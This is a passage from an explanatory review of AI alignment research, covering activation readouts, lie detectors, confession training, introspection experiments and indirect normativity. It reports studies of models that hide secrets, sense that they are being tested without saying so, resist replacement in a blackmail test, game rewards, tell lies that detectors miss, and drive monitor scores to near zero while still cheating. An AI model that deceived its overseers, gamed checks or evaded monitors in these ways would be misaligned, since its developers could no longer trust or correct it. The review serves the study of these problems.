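The researchers also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. They gave Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but specified a reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. This made odd answers more common than a random change of the same kind did, which is evidence that the explanation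 identified information the model was using. However, the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The most important use was detecting when the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. One safety test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

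Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved as expected when they changed things that should affect the belief. They took explanations at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Making prompts more realistic usually lowered the share of responses flagged and never clearly raised it. The share also rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it.

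A tool that detected artificial-looking scenarios from the text alone would pass the first two checks. The third is more informative because the prompt stays the same while the activations change. But all three show only that the measure changes in the expected direction. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, so it missed some cases.

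Five quantitative tests compared the explanations with information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly (on one test, from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model reading the whole conversation would probably do well on all five. A verbalizer could therefore pass them by guessing the conversation from the activations and then reasoning like any other reader.

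They also set up an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the model that scored its answers, and to hide this. Haiku had learned about the flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study. An AI auditor had to find the root cause of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. With the autoencoder, auditors could do this without seeing any of the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed.

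This result is strong evidence that the method is useful in practice, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer reads activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained traces of the study. An activation that suggested chocolate might have been enough for it to generate the rest from those weights. The choice of layer also matters, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned the model's individual habits but not their common cause.

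### Activation oracles

An autoencoder's description may leave out what the owner wants to know. *Activation Oracles* (2025) instead describes a copy of a language model, called an activation oracle, that is trained to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. Training used about a million examples and, for an 8-billion-parameter model, took only 10 hours on one high-end processor.

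In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers gave an oracle activations from three depths of a model and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. Since an oracle may favour whichever option comes last, they asked the question with the options in both orders and averaged the difference between the two answers' scores.

The oracle's abilities depend on its training answers. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe draws on three sources:

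- Conversations in which an instruction fixes some property in advance. If a user has asked the model to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, the right answers to questions about the model's next reply follow from that request.
- Classification tasks with yes-or-no answers.
- Ordinary web text, where the oracle sees activations from one stretch and has to predict the words before or after it.

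In all three, the training answer comes from text that anyone could read. The owner has the same problem, with labels only for the easy nights. An oracle can fit these examples equally well by reading what the model represents or by reconstructing the surrounding text and answering as a sensible reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls the second method text inversion and lists it among the main problems of current oracles, along with invented answers and vagueness. The paper proposes improvements that include better conversations, text that the model wrote itself, and activations from several layers at once. These may make an oracle more accurate, but they don't supply training answers that a reader of the text would get wrong.

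Questions can also suggest their own answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simply rewording the questions changed their scores by about ten percentage points. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. An autoencoder also produces false explanations, but if it mentions Russian unprompted, that is better evidence than an oracle answering "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

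Oracles may also fail on the information a model conceals. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that differ only in the model that supplied their training activations. Some of those models had learned to keep a particular word secret, and the paper describes the resulting failures as blind spots for specific concepts. An owner who trained an oracle on the vault's predictor would have to consider whether the oracle might develop a blind spot for tampering.

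### Models that keep a secret

To test any of these tools on concealed information, researchers need to know what the model is concealing. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a fact while refusing to reveal it:

| Secret | What the model does with it | What an auditor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about it but never says it | The word, in one guess |
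| A coded instruction in the prompt | Follows it without revealing what it says | The instruction, in five guesses |
| The user's gender | Gives advice that fits it but denies knowing it | Male or female, in one guess |

Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, the model that had learned the user's gender answered new questions that depended on it about as well as an ordinary model that had the information in its prompt.

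The auditor, a smaller language model, was told what kind of secret to look for and given whatever a method had extracted, such as a sample of the audited model's text or a list of words associated with its activations. A method's score was how often the auditor guessed the secret correctly.

Methods that used only the model's inputs and outputs did best in all three settings. The most successful ones had the model continue a text instead of answering a direct question. Methods that used the model's activations also consistently beat simple baselines, but by smaller margins.

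Some of the three secrets test a reporter better than others. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that someone can sometimes guess the secret word from the hints alone, so a simulated reader might guess it too. The gender setting is a better test because the model's advice often looks ordinary. A reporter that relied on the model's denial would be right only half the time, while one that read the activations could be right every time. A very attentive reader might still work out the answer from many replies.

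These models could also state their secrets in words, and the best methods relied on that ability. The vault's predictor forecasts video and may never have connected its variables for the diamond with any sentence. Success at getting a model to state what it withholds is only indirectly relevant to such a predictor.

### Training a model to confess

It might be simpler to train the AI to admit what it has done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model answers the user as usual, then writes a separate report called a confession. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* explains that the confession lists the requirements the answer should have met, assesses the answer, and notes anything the model was unsure about. Training rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating on a test raises the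 confession's reward and doesn't lower the answer's.

The results on a version of GPT-5 were fairly good. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved, in 11 of the evaluations. Five of the evaluations looked for hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model makes up:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
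| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in about a fifth of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. For an owner deciding whether to trust a plan, such false alarms are much less harmful than missed tampering. The published figures don't account for 4.7% of cases.

OpenAI's researchers argue that confessions should be easier to judge than answers, because checking one admitted fault is easier than finding every fault in a long answer. A model should also find it easier to give convincing evidence of its misbehaviour when that misbehaviour is worse and more deliberate. They also found that models were more likely to leave something out of a confession when they had misunderstood the task than when they had broken the rules on purpose.

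The argument is sound when the judge can check. Suppose, as a simplification, that a confession earns 1 if the judge considers it honest and 0 otherwise. Let $v$ be the probability that the judge accepts a true admission, and $c$ the probability that the judge catches a false denial. Admitting earns $v$ on average and denying earns $1-c$, so training favours admission when

$$v + c > 1.$$

With $v = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, admitting earns 0.9 and denying earns 0.7, so even a judge who misses most lies can encourage honesty. For a perfect forgery, $c = 0$ and denying earns 1. Admitting earns as much only if the judge accepts every true admission, and with any doubt it earns less. A human simulator would therefore admit to whatever the judge could discover and deny everything else.

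The model might be honest in those cases anyway, out of a habit it acquired elsewhere. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* makes this argument with the diamond example. If training has mostly reinforced a persona that really wants to protect the diamond, some accidental reward for fooling people need not make a manipulative persona dominant. The commenter calls this a reasonable possibility, not a proof, and notes that current models still often exploit flaws in their rewards.

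*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) gives some evidence for such a habit. The researchers trained agents to use a reporting tool whenever the agents secretly misbehaved. Across 15 environments not used in training, undetected successful attacks fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1. The habit also carried over from misbehaviour the researchers had requested to unrequested misbehaviour.

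In these experiments, the researchers knew what the agent had done, and its actions alone usually showed that it had broken a rule. The tests therefore measure whether an agent will disclose something it can already describe, not whether it can report a fact about the diamond that appears only in its predictor's latent state.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

A language model can give a convincing description of what is going on inside it whether or not the description is true, because it was trained on many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts. A comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* describes learning from such text as training in acting rather than introspection. This training could produce a human simulator that reports on the model itself.

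*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a way to check a model's answers about its internal states. Lindsey chose a concept, such as bread, and added its activation pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The conversation never mentioned bread, so someone who read only the text would have no reason to name it.

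The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and Opus 4.1 raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Asking Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual raised its success rate to 42%. The ability disappeared when Lindsey injected the concept at a layer that was too early or too late. He calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

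Unlike most of the tests above, this design separates a report about activations from a reader's inference about the conversation. But a correct answer may still not be introspection. An injection might make the model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything, and a pattern associated with bread tends to make the model more likely to write "bread". The absence of false positives in trials without an injection doesn't rule this out, because nothing was pushing the model towards "yes" in those trials.

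*Introspection or entropy?* tests this explanation on open-weight models. It compares how much an injection raises the probability of "yes" for questions about injected thoughts and for unrelated factual questions. The author concludes that current open-weight models do not meet the conditions for introspection.

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* reports more mixed evidence from another open model. The model almost always denied noticing anything, but an injection made "yes" slightly more probable. The effect was much larger when the prompt explained how a model might detect injections. Vague, poetic or technically wrong explanations, including some about echoes and resonance, also made it much larger. The model may have some sensitivity to its own activations, but its reports depend heavily on how the question is framed.

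In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a convincing test of introspection should be impossible to pass using only the model's input, and should require the model to represent its own internal states, not just the task. They reexamined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learn to predict labels based on their own hidden states, but classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. In the other, models have to detect tampering with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish it from changes to the input text. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models detected that something was odd without identifying where.

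A test that met the requirement about the input would also exclude human simulators. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues add a requirement about computation. On their definition, a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to reason about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

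*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviews a year of this work and repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, and he thinks they generally undermine the case for it. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AI systems, regardless of what is happening in their activations. He considers the question open because only the leading companies can examine the most promising models. But since simpler explanations account for much of the apparent introspection in open models, he argues that those companies now have to show that theirs are different.

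Current models are also unreliable on much simpler facts about themselves. In *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. They identified their family but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own abilities, and models barely revised their estimates when they could search the web and test themselves with code. Variengien suggests that models' self-descriptions may come more from text about earlier models than from anything they have done.

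## What happens when a readout of the model becomes the reward

Suppose the vault's owner has a probe that detects whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and it is correct on 99.9% of recorded nights. The owner can use the probe to check plans that the system chose for other reasons, or can make the probe's score the reward. Once the score is the reward, a plan can raise it either by keeping the diamond safer or by leading to an internal state that the probe misreads as a safe diamond.

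Accuracy on recorded nights is a poor guide to which of these will happen. Suppose that one candidate plan in a thousand loses the diamond but scores higher than any plan that keeps it. A planner that draws $N$ candidates at random and picks the highest score will end up with one of these plans with probability

$$1 - 0.999^N,$$

which is about 10% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. The probe hasn't changed. The planner has just had more chances to find its mistakes.

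Experiments on this problem use three set-ups, which differ in what the optimisation can change. (A policy is the model that chooses the actions or writes the answers.)

| Set-up | What changes | What the readout reads | How a false high score can arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Only the plan | A frozen predictor's latent state | The plan leads to a state that the predictor or the readout gets wrong |
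| Training on the policy's own activations | The policy | The same policy | The policy gives answers that the readout already misreads, or starts to encode them differently |
| Training with a separate detector | The policy | Another model, which stays fixed | The policy gives answers that the detector misreads |

### Planning against a frozen predictor

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how the quality of plans changes as a planner searches for longer. It uses published world models whose planners aim for the encoding of a goal image. In one task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in the next room. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted distance to the goal, sampled new ones near those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator.

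The plan solved 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance kept falling. At round 10, about 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from working ones, with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved in earlier rounds. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

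*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) argues that this can happen with any optimiser that concentrates on errors rare in the training data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) proposes one remedy, which is to keep training the world model on the trajectories the planner produces. Tian and colleagues instead left the world model unchanged and added a consistency check. A small network infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. On the door task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. It brought no significant gain to the six combinations that had lost few problems.

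But the check catches bad predictions, and the vault's predictor may be entirely right about the tampering plan. In that case the mistake is in the readout, and the plan's actions would still match its predicted states. Everitt and colleagues' belief-based rewards also depend on a correct reading of the state. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a closer case, in which a reward was computed from the internal features of a robot's controller, which a small pilot study had linked to success. Picking actions by this reward produced much higher scores than picking at random, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

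### Training a model on its own activations

Training can also change how the policy encodes information. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tasks with a loophole that let it earn reward without doing the job. They repeated every experiment ten times. On their standard coding problems, the model ended up cheating in every run without a monitor, and still did in most runs when they penalised answers that a probe or an AI judge flagged.

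The monitors' accuracy before training did not predict this. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with errors at random, did as well as or better than real monitors that had tested as at least equally accurate. The rewards help to explain why. Code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flag cost 3. The model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time at random, the average rewards are

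$$\text{cheating: } 3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad \text{trying: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25,$$

so honest attempts pay better. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, however. If it always misses one kind of cheating, a policy that sticks to that kind earns the full 3.5.

To find out why the probe's scores became wrong, Wong and colleagues also ran the probe on the original model's activations for the same answers. At first, the policy gave answers that the probe would have scored wrongly even from the original model's activations. The policy's own activations shifted only later, when cheating was already common, and this lowered the score further. Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented this shift, but in some runs the policy still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start.

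They then combined a more sensitive threshold and easier problems with either discarding (for probes) or a stronger judge. In a medical chat task, where the loophole was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this cut the rate of such answers by 22 percentage points with a probe and 23 with a judge, down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the loophole was to invent facts, the judge cut the rate by 86 points but the probe by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned.

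A probe doesn't have to stay fixed while the policy changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that keep learning from the current policy's activations. Here the probe's score was the main training signal, alongside a penalty for drifting from the original model. With frozen probes for harmful answers, the probe's objection fell to zero, while a separate score for harmfulness, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Updating the probes after every step reduced harmful answers substantially. For honesty, the test was whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes:

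| Qwen3-14B | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.47 |
| Trained against one updated linear probe | 0.63 |
| Trained against a set of updated non-linear probes | 0.70 |
| Trained against a set of updated linear probes | 0.75 |

General ability hardly changed, and the honest answers were coherent. The results for harmfulness were more mixed, because the models almost never refused a harmful request outright and many of their answers were disrupted text, which is harmless but unwanted. The probe penalised one property but did not specify what a good answer would look like.

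A low monitor score at the end of training doesn't show that the policy is behaving well. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained models against two monitors that estimated how early a model had settled on its answer. The median monitor score was zero in all six runs, but three runs cheated on 9% to 16% of problems and the other three on roughly 90%. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. The study is small, but a few such runs are enough to show that developers need a separate test of behaviour.

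### Lie detectors and labels

In the third set-up, the detector reads a model that training never changes, so the policy cannot raise its score by encoding things differently. But the policy can still learn to give answers that the detector gets wrong.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a probe for lies on 5% of the examples, whose correct labels stood for the work of expensive, careful reviewers. For the rest, they simulated cheap reviewers who liked lies unless the detector had flagged them:

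| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The simulated reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The policy then learned from their choices. If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, an ordinary lie earns

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

on average. This is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever $t$ is above a third, so a policy that couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch should be honest with even a mediocre detector.

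In GRPO training, the policy writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score best. Policies trained this way lied in over 85% of their answers when the lie detector caught less than roughly 70% of the lies in the data. At a 70% detection rate, an ordinary lie would have received an average reward of about −0.1, so these policies must have learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Direct tests confirmed that the detector missed most of their lies.

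Three conditions made the difference:

- **The detector's accuracy.** With GRPO, a detector that caught 95% of lies produced a policy that lied 8% of the time, while one that caught 57% produced a policy that lied 93% of the time.
- **Exploration.** The other method, DPO, learns only from the prepared pairs of answers, so the policy never tries out answers of its own. Its policies lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.
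- **Staying close to an honest model.** GRPO training included a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a mostly honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty ($\beta$ below 0.05) led to about 90% undetected lies, and a stronger one brought lying towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

The first condition may become harder to meet. GRPO used a reward model trained on the reviewers' preferences. When Cundy and Gleave gave this reward model better information about which lies the detector caught, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies to keep the policy honest, up from about 60% in the comparable test. More capable reward models might require even better detectors. The vault's owner also can't measure the catch rate on perfect forgeries.

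### Features as rewards

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used a similar separation to reduce false statements in *Features as Rewards* (2026). Their policy, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, wrote long factual answers. One pair of probes found claims that were probably false, and the policy then had to retract, correct or keep each one. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections. All four were trained on verdicts from a larger model, which could search the web for some of those verdicts. During training of the policy, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the policy's text.

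The full system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model, but most of this did not come from a more truthful policy:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false statements on its own | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged statements | 13 |

Only the first figure bears on using readouts as rewards. It doesn't seem to come from caution, because the trained policy made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6). The probes also ranked corrections about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but accept that further optimisation might change this. Scoring the first 300 steps with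 the probes cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for the larger model with web search.

### Should anyone train on readouts?

Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", after a 2025 post by Zvi Mowshowitz. If developers penalise every bad thought they can detect, the same thoughts may persist where the detector can't find them. Satya Benson raised this worry about Goodfire's plans in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argued that interpretability tools should be the "held-out test set for alignment", meaning they should provide evidence about a model that its training has not already optimised.

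Goodfire's *Intentional Design* argues instead for using interpretability to guide training. It compares training to a very expensive lottery ticket, since developers find out what they have made only afterwards. Nanda doesn't know whether the technique would do more good than harm in the most advanced models, but he thinks it could help safety a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out.

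The critics are clearly right about a frozen probe that reads the policy being trained. The dispute is about the safeguards, and the evidence on those is mixed.

A frozen copy prevents the policy from gaining reward by changing its own encoding, but the policy can still find text that produces a wrong readout from the copy. Less drastic measures may also protect the encoding. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a finding by Fel and colleagues that a probe stays largely reliable after training on its score, provided that training doesn't backpropagate through the probe. Wong and colleagues' penalties also met that condition, but the activations still shifted.

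The best evidence for training on readouts comes from probes fitted after training. In the experiments with updated probes, new linear probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before, so training did not remove the information. Wehner and Fritz (2025) had earlier reported a similar result for toxic language in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. But updating a probe and fitting a new one both require labelled examples, which the vault's owner has only for easy nights.

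Detectors held out of training can share the weaknesses of the detector used in the reward. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percentage points over three runs. Three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, lost between 30 and 34 points on the same answers. A held-out detector should therefore work quite differently from the one in the reward.

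Even a probe that nobody trains the model against may need a new cut-off after the model is trained. Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models for claims that no checker had verified, and ten of them learned to bluff about logic problems. A probe from before training still usually ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But with its original cut-off, it would have called 55% to 98% of the false cases true. Resetting the cut-off would again have required cases with known answers.

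A detector also stops being fully held out once developers act on its results. If they train twenty versions of a model and release the one the detector scores best, they have selected for that score, though far more weakly than thousands of training steps would.

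## Basing preferences on humans as the model represents them

Even with a monitored or carefully trained readout, someone alive today must judge what it shows. The vault's owner can do that for a diamond, but an AI that plans decades ahead may bring about things that nobody yet has the concepts to judge. Christiano and colleagues mention an alien form of life whose moral value might depend on ideas that people haven't had yet. An honest reporter couldn't settle whether to protect that life, because narrow questions cover only what people already understand.

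The predictor also forecasts people, including future people who will know more than anyone does now. A preference could be based on what those people would think, so nobody today would have to evaluate states they can't understand.

### Choosing whom to trust

An appendix to the 2021 report describes a scheme of this kind, under the heading "indirect normativity". It takes for granted that the AI answers narrow questions honestly, and works like this:

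1. The AI considers many possible futures. They contain many possible people, including later versions of the owner.
2. The owner asks narrow questions about what would happen to these people over the next 24 hours, and picks the one they would most trust to make the next choice. This will usually be the owner as of tomorrow, but it could be somebody wiser. Call this person $H_1$.
3. $H_1$ picks $H_2$ from the same set of futures. Since $H_1$ doesn't exist yet, the AI has to predict what $H_1$ would ask and choose.
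4. The process repeats many times.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

In symbols, let $H_0$ be the owner, $W$ the set of possible people, and $u_H(h)$ how much $H$ would like to hand over to $h$. Then

$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{h \in W} u_{H_t}(h), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a v_{H_n}(a),$$

where $v_{H_n}(a)$ is how much the last delegate would like action $a$.

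The report's own illustration covers only one step, in which the owner compares two versions of themselves tomorrow, one if the AI locks the door and one if it doesn't. Only the second has missed a meal, so the owner picks the first. The remaining steps below are invented, and in them the AI is also deciding whether to mine a stretch of seabed where unfamiliar organisms live.

| Who chooses | Candidates | Choice |
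|---|---|---|
| The owner today | The owner tomorrow, with the door locked or unlocked | Locked ($H_1$), who has eaten |
| $H_1$ | $H_1$ a year later, after studying biology or after a year of quarrelling online | The student ($H_2$) |
| $H_2$ | $H_2$ at seventy, or a colleague who has studied the organisms for thirty years | The colleague ($H_3$) |

If the AI predicts that $H_3$ would rate mining now at 0.1 and leaving the seabed alone at 0.8, it leaves the seabed alone. The owner only had to compare a tomorrow in which they are hungry with one in which they are not.

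Christiano and colleagues separate the choice of people from the choice of actions to keep the description simple. In a fuller version, every delegate would also have some say about the world they prefer, and AI assistants could debate which delegate to trust.

### Are narrow questions enough?

If this works, the AI never has to explain the organisms to the owner. The argument that it works rests on five premises, which Christiano and colleagues say have only "a good chance" of being enough for safety.

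This approach requires that an AI can keep people safe with a small share of its resources, even while it carries out complicated plans to gain influence on their behalf. If safety used up most of its resources, AIs that ignored people would outcompete it. Food and shelter probably take few resources compared with what a powerful AI could produce. Defence may take many more, since an attacker with an engineered virus needs to succeed only once. Christiano and colleagues state this requirement as an assumption and give no evidence that it holds.

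This approach also requires that hard choices can wait. Until they are settled, the AI would do what current moral views clearly require and keep other options open. Waiting is reasonable for many questions, but some options expire. If a rival company will mine the seabed next month, the AI affects what happens to the organisms even by doing nothing. According to *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Kosoy is pessimistic about plans that leave such decisions to future humanity, because she expects some of them to be locked in no matter what people do.

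The third premise is that safe futures contain no borderline cases, so any doubt about whether people are alive and well is already a bad sign. Medical implants complicate this premise. A patient with epilepsy might welcome an implant that controls some neurons, but Christiano and colleagues list neurons controlled by tiny computers among the ways a normal-looking future could be bad. The owner could reject every such future and lose some good treatments, or could ask who installed the implant and whether the patient agreed. The chain helps here because each delegate judges only a short step. A person living centuries from now might seem ordinary to the delegate just before them, even if they would seem strange to today's owner.

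Fourth, the AI has to predict what the delegates would say. The seabed example requires too much, since Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict distant people's opinions in any detail. They think it only needs to know that future people will want to be safe and to have resources and choices left. An AI seeking power for itself would have to reason in much the same way about resources and about passing them to later copies of itself, so an equally capable AI should be able to reason this way on people's behalf.

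A rough forecast could be enough for the seabed. Suppose mining now is worth 10 if the organisms turn out not to matter and $-100$ if they do. Waiting until someone knows is worth 8 if they don't matter and 0 if they do. If $p$ is the probability that they matter, waiting is better when

$$8(1-p) > 10(1-p) - 100p,$$

which holds for any $p$ above about 2%. The AI can get this right without knowing what $H_3$ would conclude, though only because waiting is cheap in the example.

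The last premise is that the delegates are reasonable. Christiano and colleagues assume that the delegates can follow arguments at least as complex as those in the 2021 report, which is a fairly demanding requirement.

None of this helps if the reports are dishonest. Suppose the reporter is a human simulator, and one of tomorrow's candidates is an actor who looks and talks like the owner. The simulator will report that the actor is the owner, safe and well, because the owner would believe that from the footage. If the owner then picks the actor, the actor will control every later choice. Delegation therefore needs a solution to the reporter problem, and it makes the first few answers extremely important.

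### Small errors and disagreements

Even with honest answers, a handover could pass control to someone with badly distorted judgement. Suppose each handover has a chance $\epsilon$ of doing this, and later delegates never repair the damage. The chance that the chain survives $n$ handovers is $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With one handover a day for thirty years and $\epsilon = 0.01\%$, that is $0.9999^{10950}$, or about a third. Longer steps would mean fewer handovers, but the owner would find each one harder to judge.

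Christiano and colleagues reply that people already make daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hope that their future selves will still have good judgement. They add that people can be as cautious about gradual change as they would be without AI.

That reply is fair for ordinary growth, but the scheme also involves picking a favourite from, say, a million possible versions of tomorrow, which nobody does in ordinary life. The version that looks best out of a million is more likely than a typical one to look good for a bad reason, just as a planner that compares more plans is more likely to find ones that a probe misjudges. Christiano and colleagues briefly acknowledge this danger and suggest that the owner might prefer to delegate to a distribution of people instead of a single favourite.

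Distributions over future people are unavoidable anyway, since the AI can't be certain who will exist tomorrow. A random member of one day's distribution could evaluate the next day's, but this requires a rule for combining delegates who disagree. Suppose two delegates are equally likely. One rates plan X at 1 and plan Y at 0, while the other rates X at 0 and Y at 10. Averaging gives Y a score of 5 and X a score of 0.5. If both delegates have to use a scale from 0 to 1, the plans tie. The delegates' preferences don't determine which scale is right. Christiano and colleagues think such questions have answers but don't give any.

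The scheme also needs answers about conditional futures, such as what the owner would say next week if the AI did one thing now and another later. A delegate who has no food for the night may wish the AI had acted differently last week, and the AI should anticipate that before it acts. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that an AI could answer these questions, but they point out that any long-range planner must at least implicitly consider them.

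### Manipulation that no question reveals

Somebody else can change a delegate's values even if the delegate is fed, healthy and free. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement. The owner watches it, and five years later sincerely decides to devote their life to paperclips. Narrow questions can't reveal this manipulation, because the owner can't distinguish the advertisement's effect from chance.

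The proposed answer relies on manipulation being rare unless someone works hard to bring it about. It doesn't try to detect manipulation, and nobody has to understand how the manipulation works. Suppose the owner could have seen any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. In 999 cases the owner would later rate a world full of paperclips at 0, and in one case at 1. The average rating is 0.001, so the AI shouldn't pursue paperclips, even if the owner actually saw the unusual advertisement.

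This is harder when the manipulator is another AI. The owner's AI then has to answer questions about what the other AI might have done instead, and Christiano and colleagues don't know whether it could. They hope that if an AI can reason in general terms about an opponent's plans, it can use the same reasoning to consider the alternatives.

The owner's own AI can't be fully trusted either, because making future people pleased may be easier for it than serving them well. The remedy is to have the people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making people easy to please doesn't improve the score of the world they live in. The judges may then have different preferences from the people they are judging for, which Christiano and colleagues consider a serious complication.

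The averaging can also give the wrong answer without a manipulator. Suppose that people slowly lose their reason in almost any atmosphere except the one they evolved in. If the AI averages over many possible atmospheres, the mad conclusions outnumber the sane ones. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those people are adapted to, rather than to whatever happens by default, which may include someone else's manipulation. So the AI needs some idea of which conditions good reasoning depends on. They call the approach their best guess and leave formalizing it to later work.

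### Working out what a modelled person wants

Delegation relies on what modelled people would say. An alternative is to infer a utility function from how a modelled person acts and have the AI maximise it.

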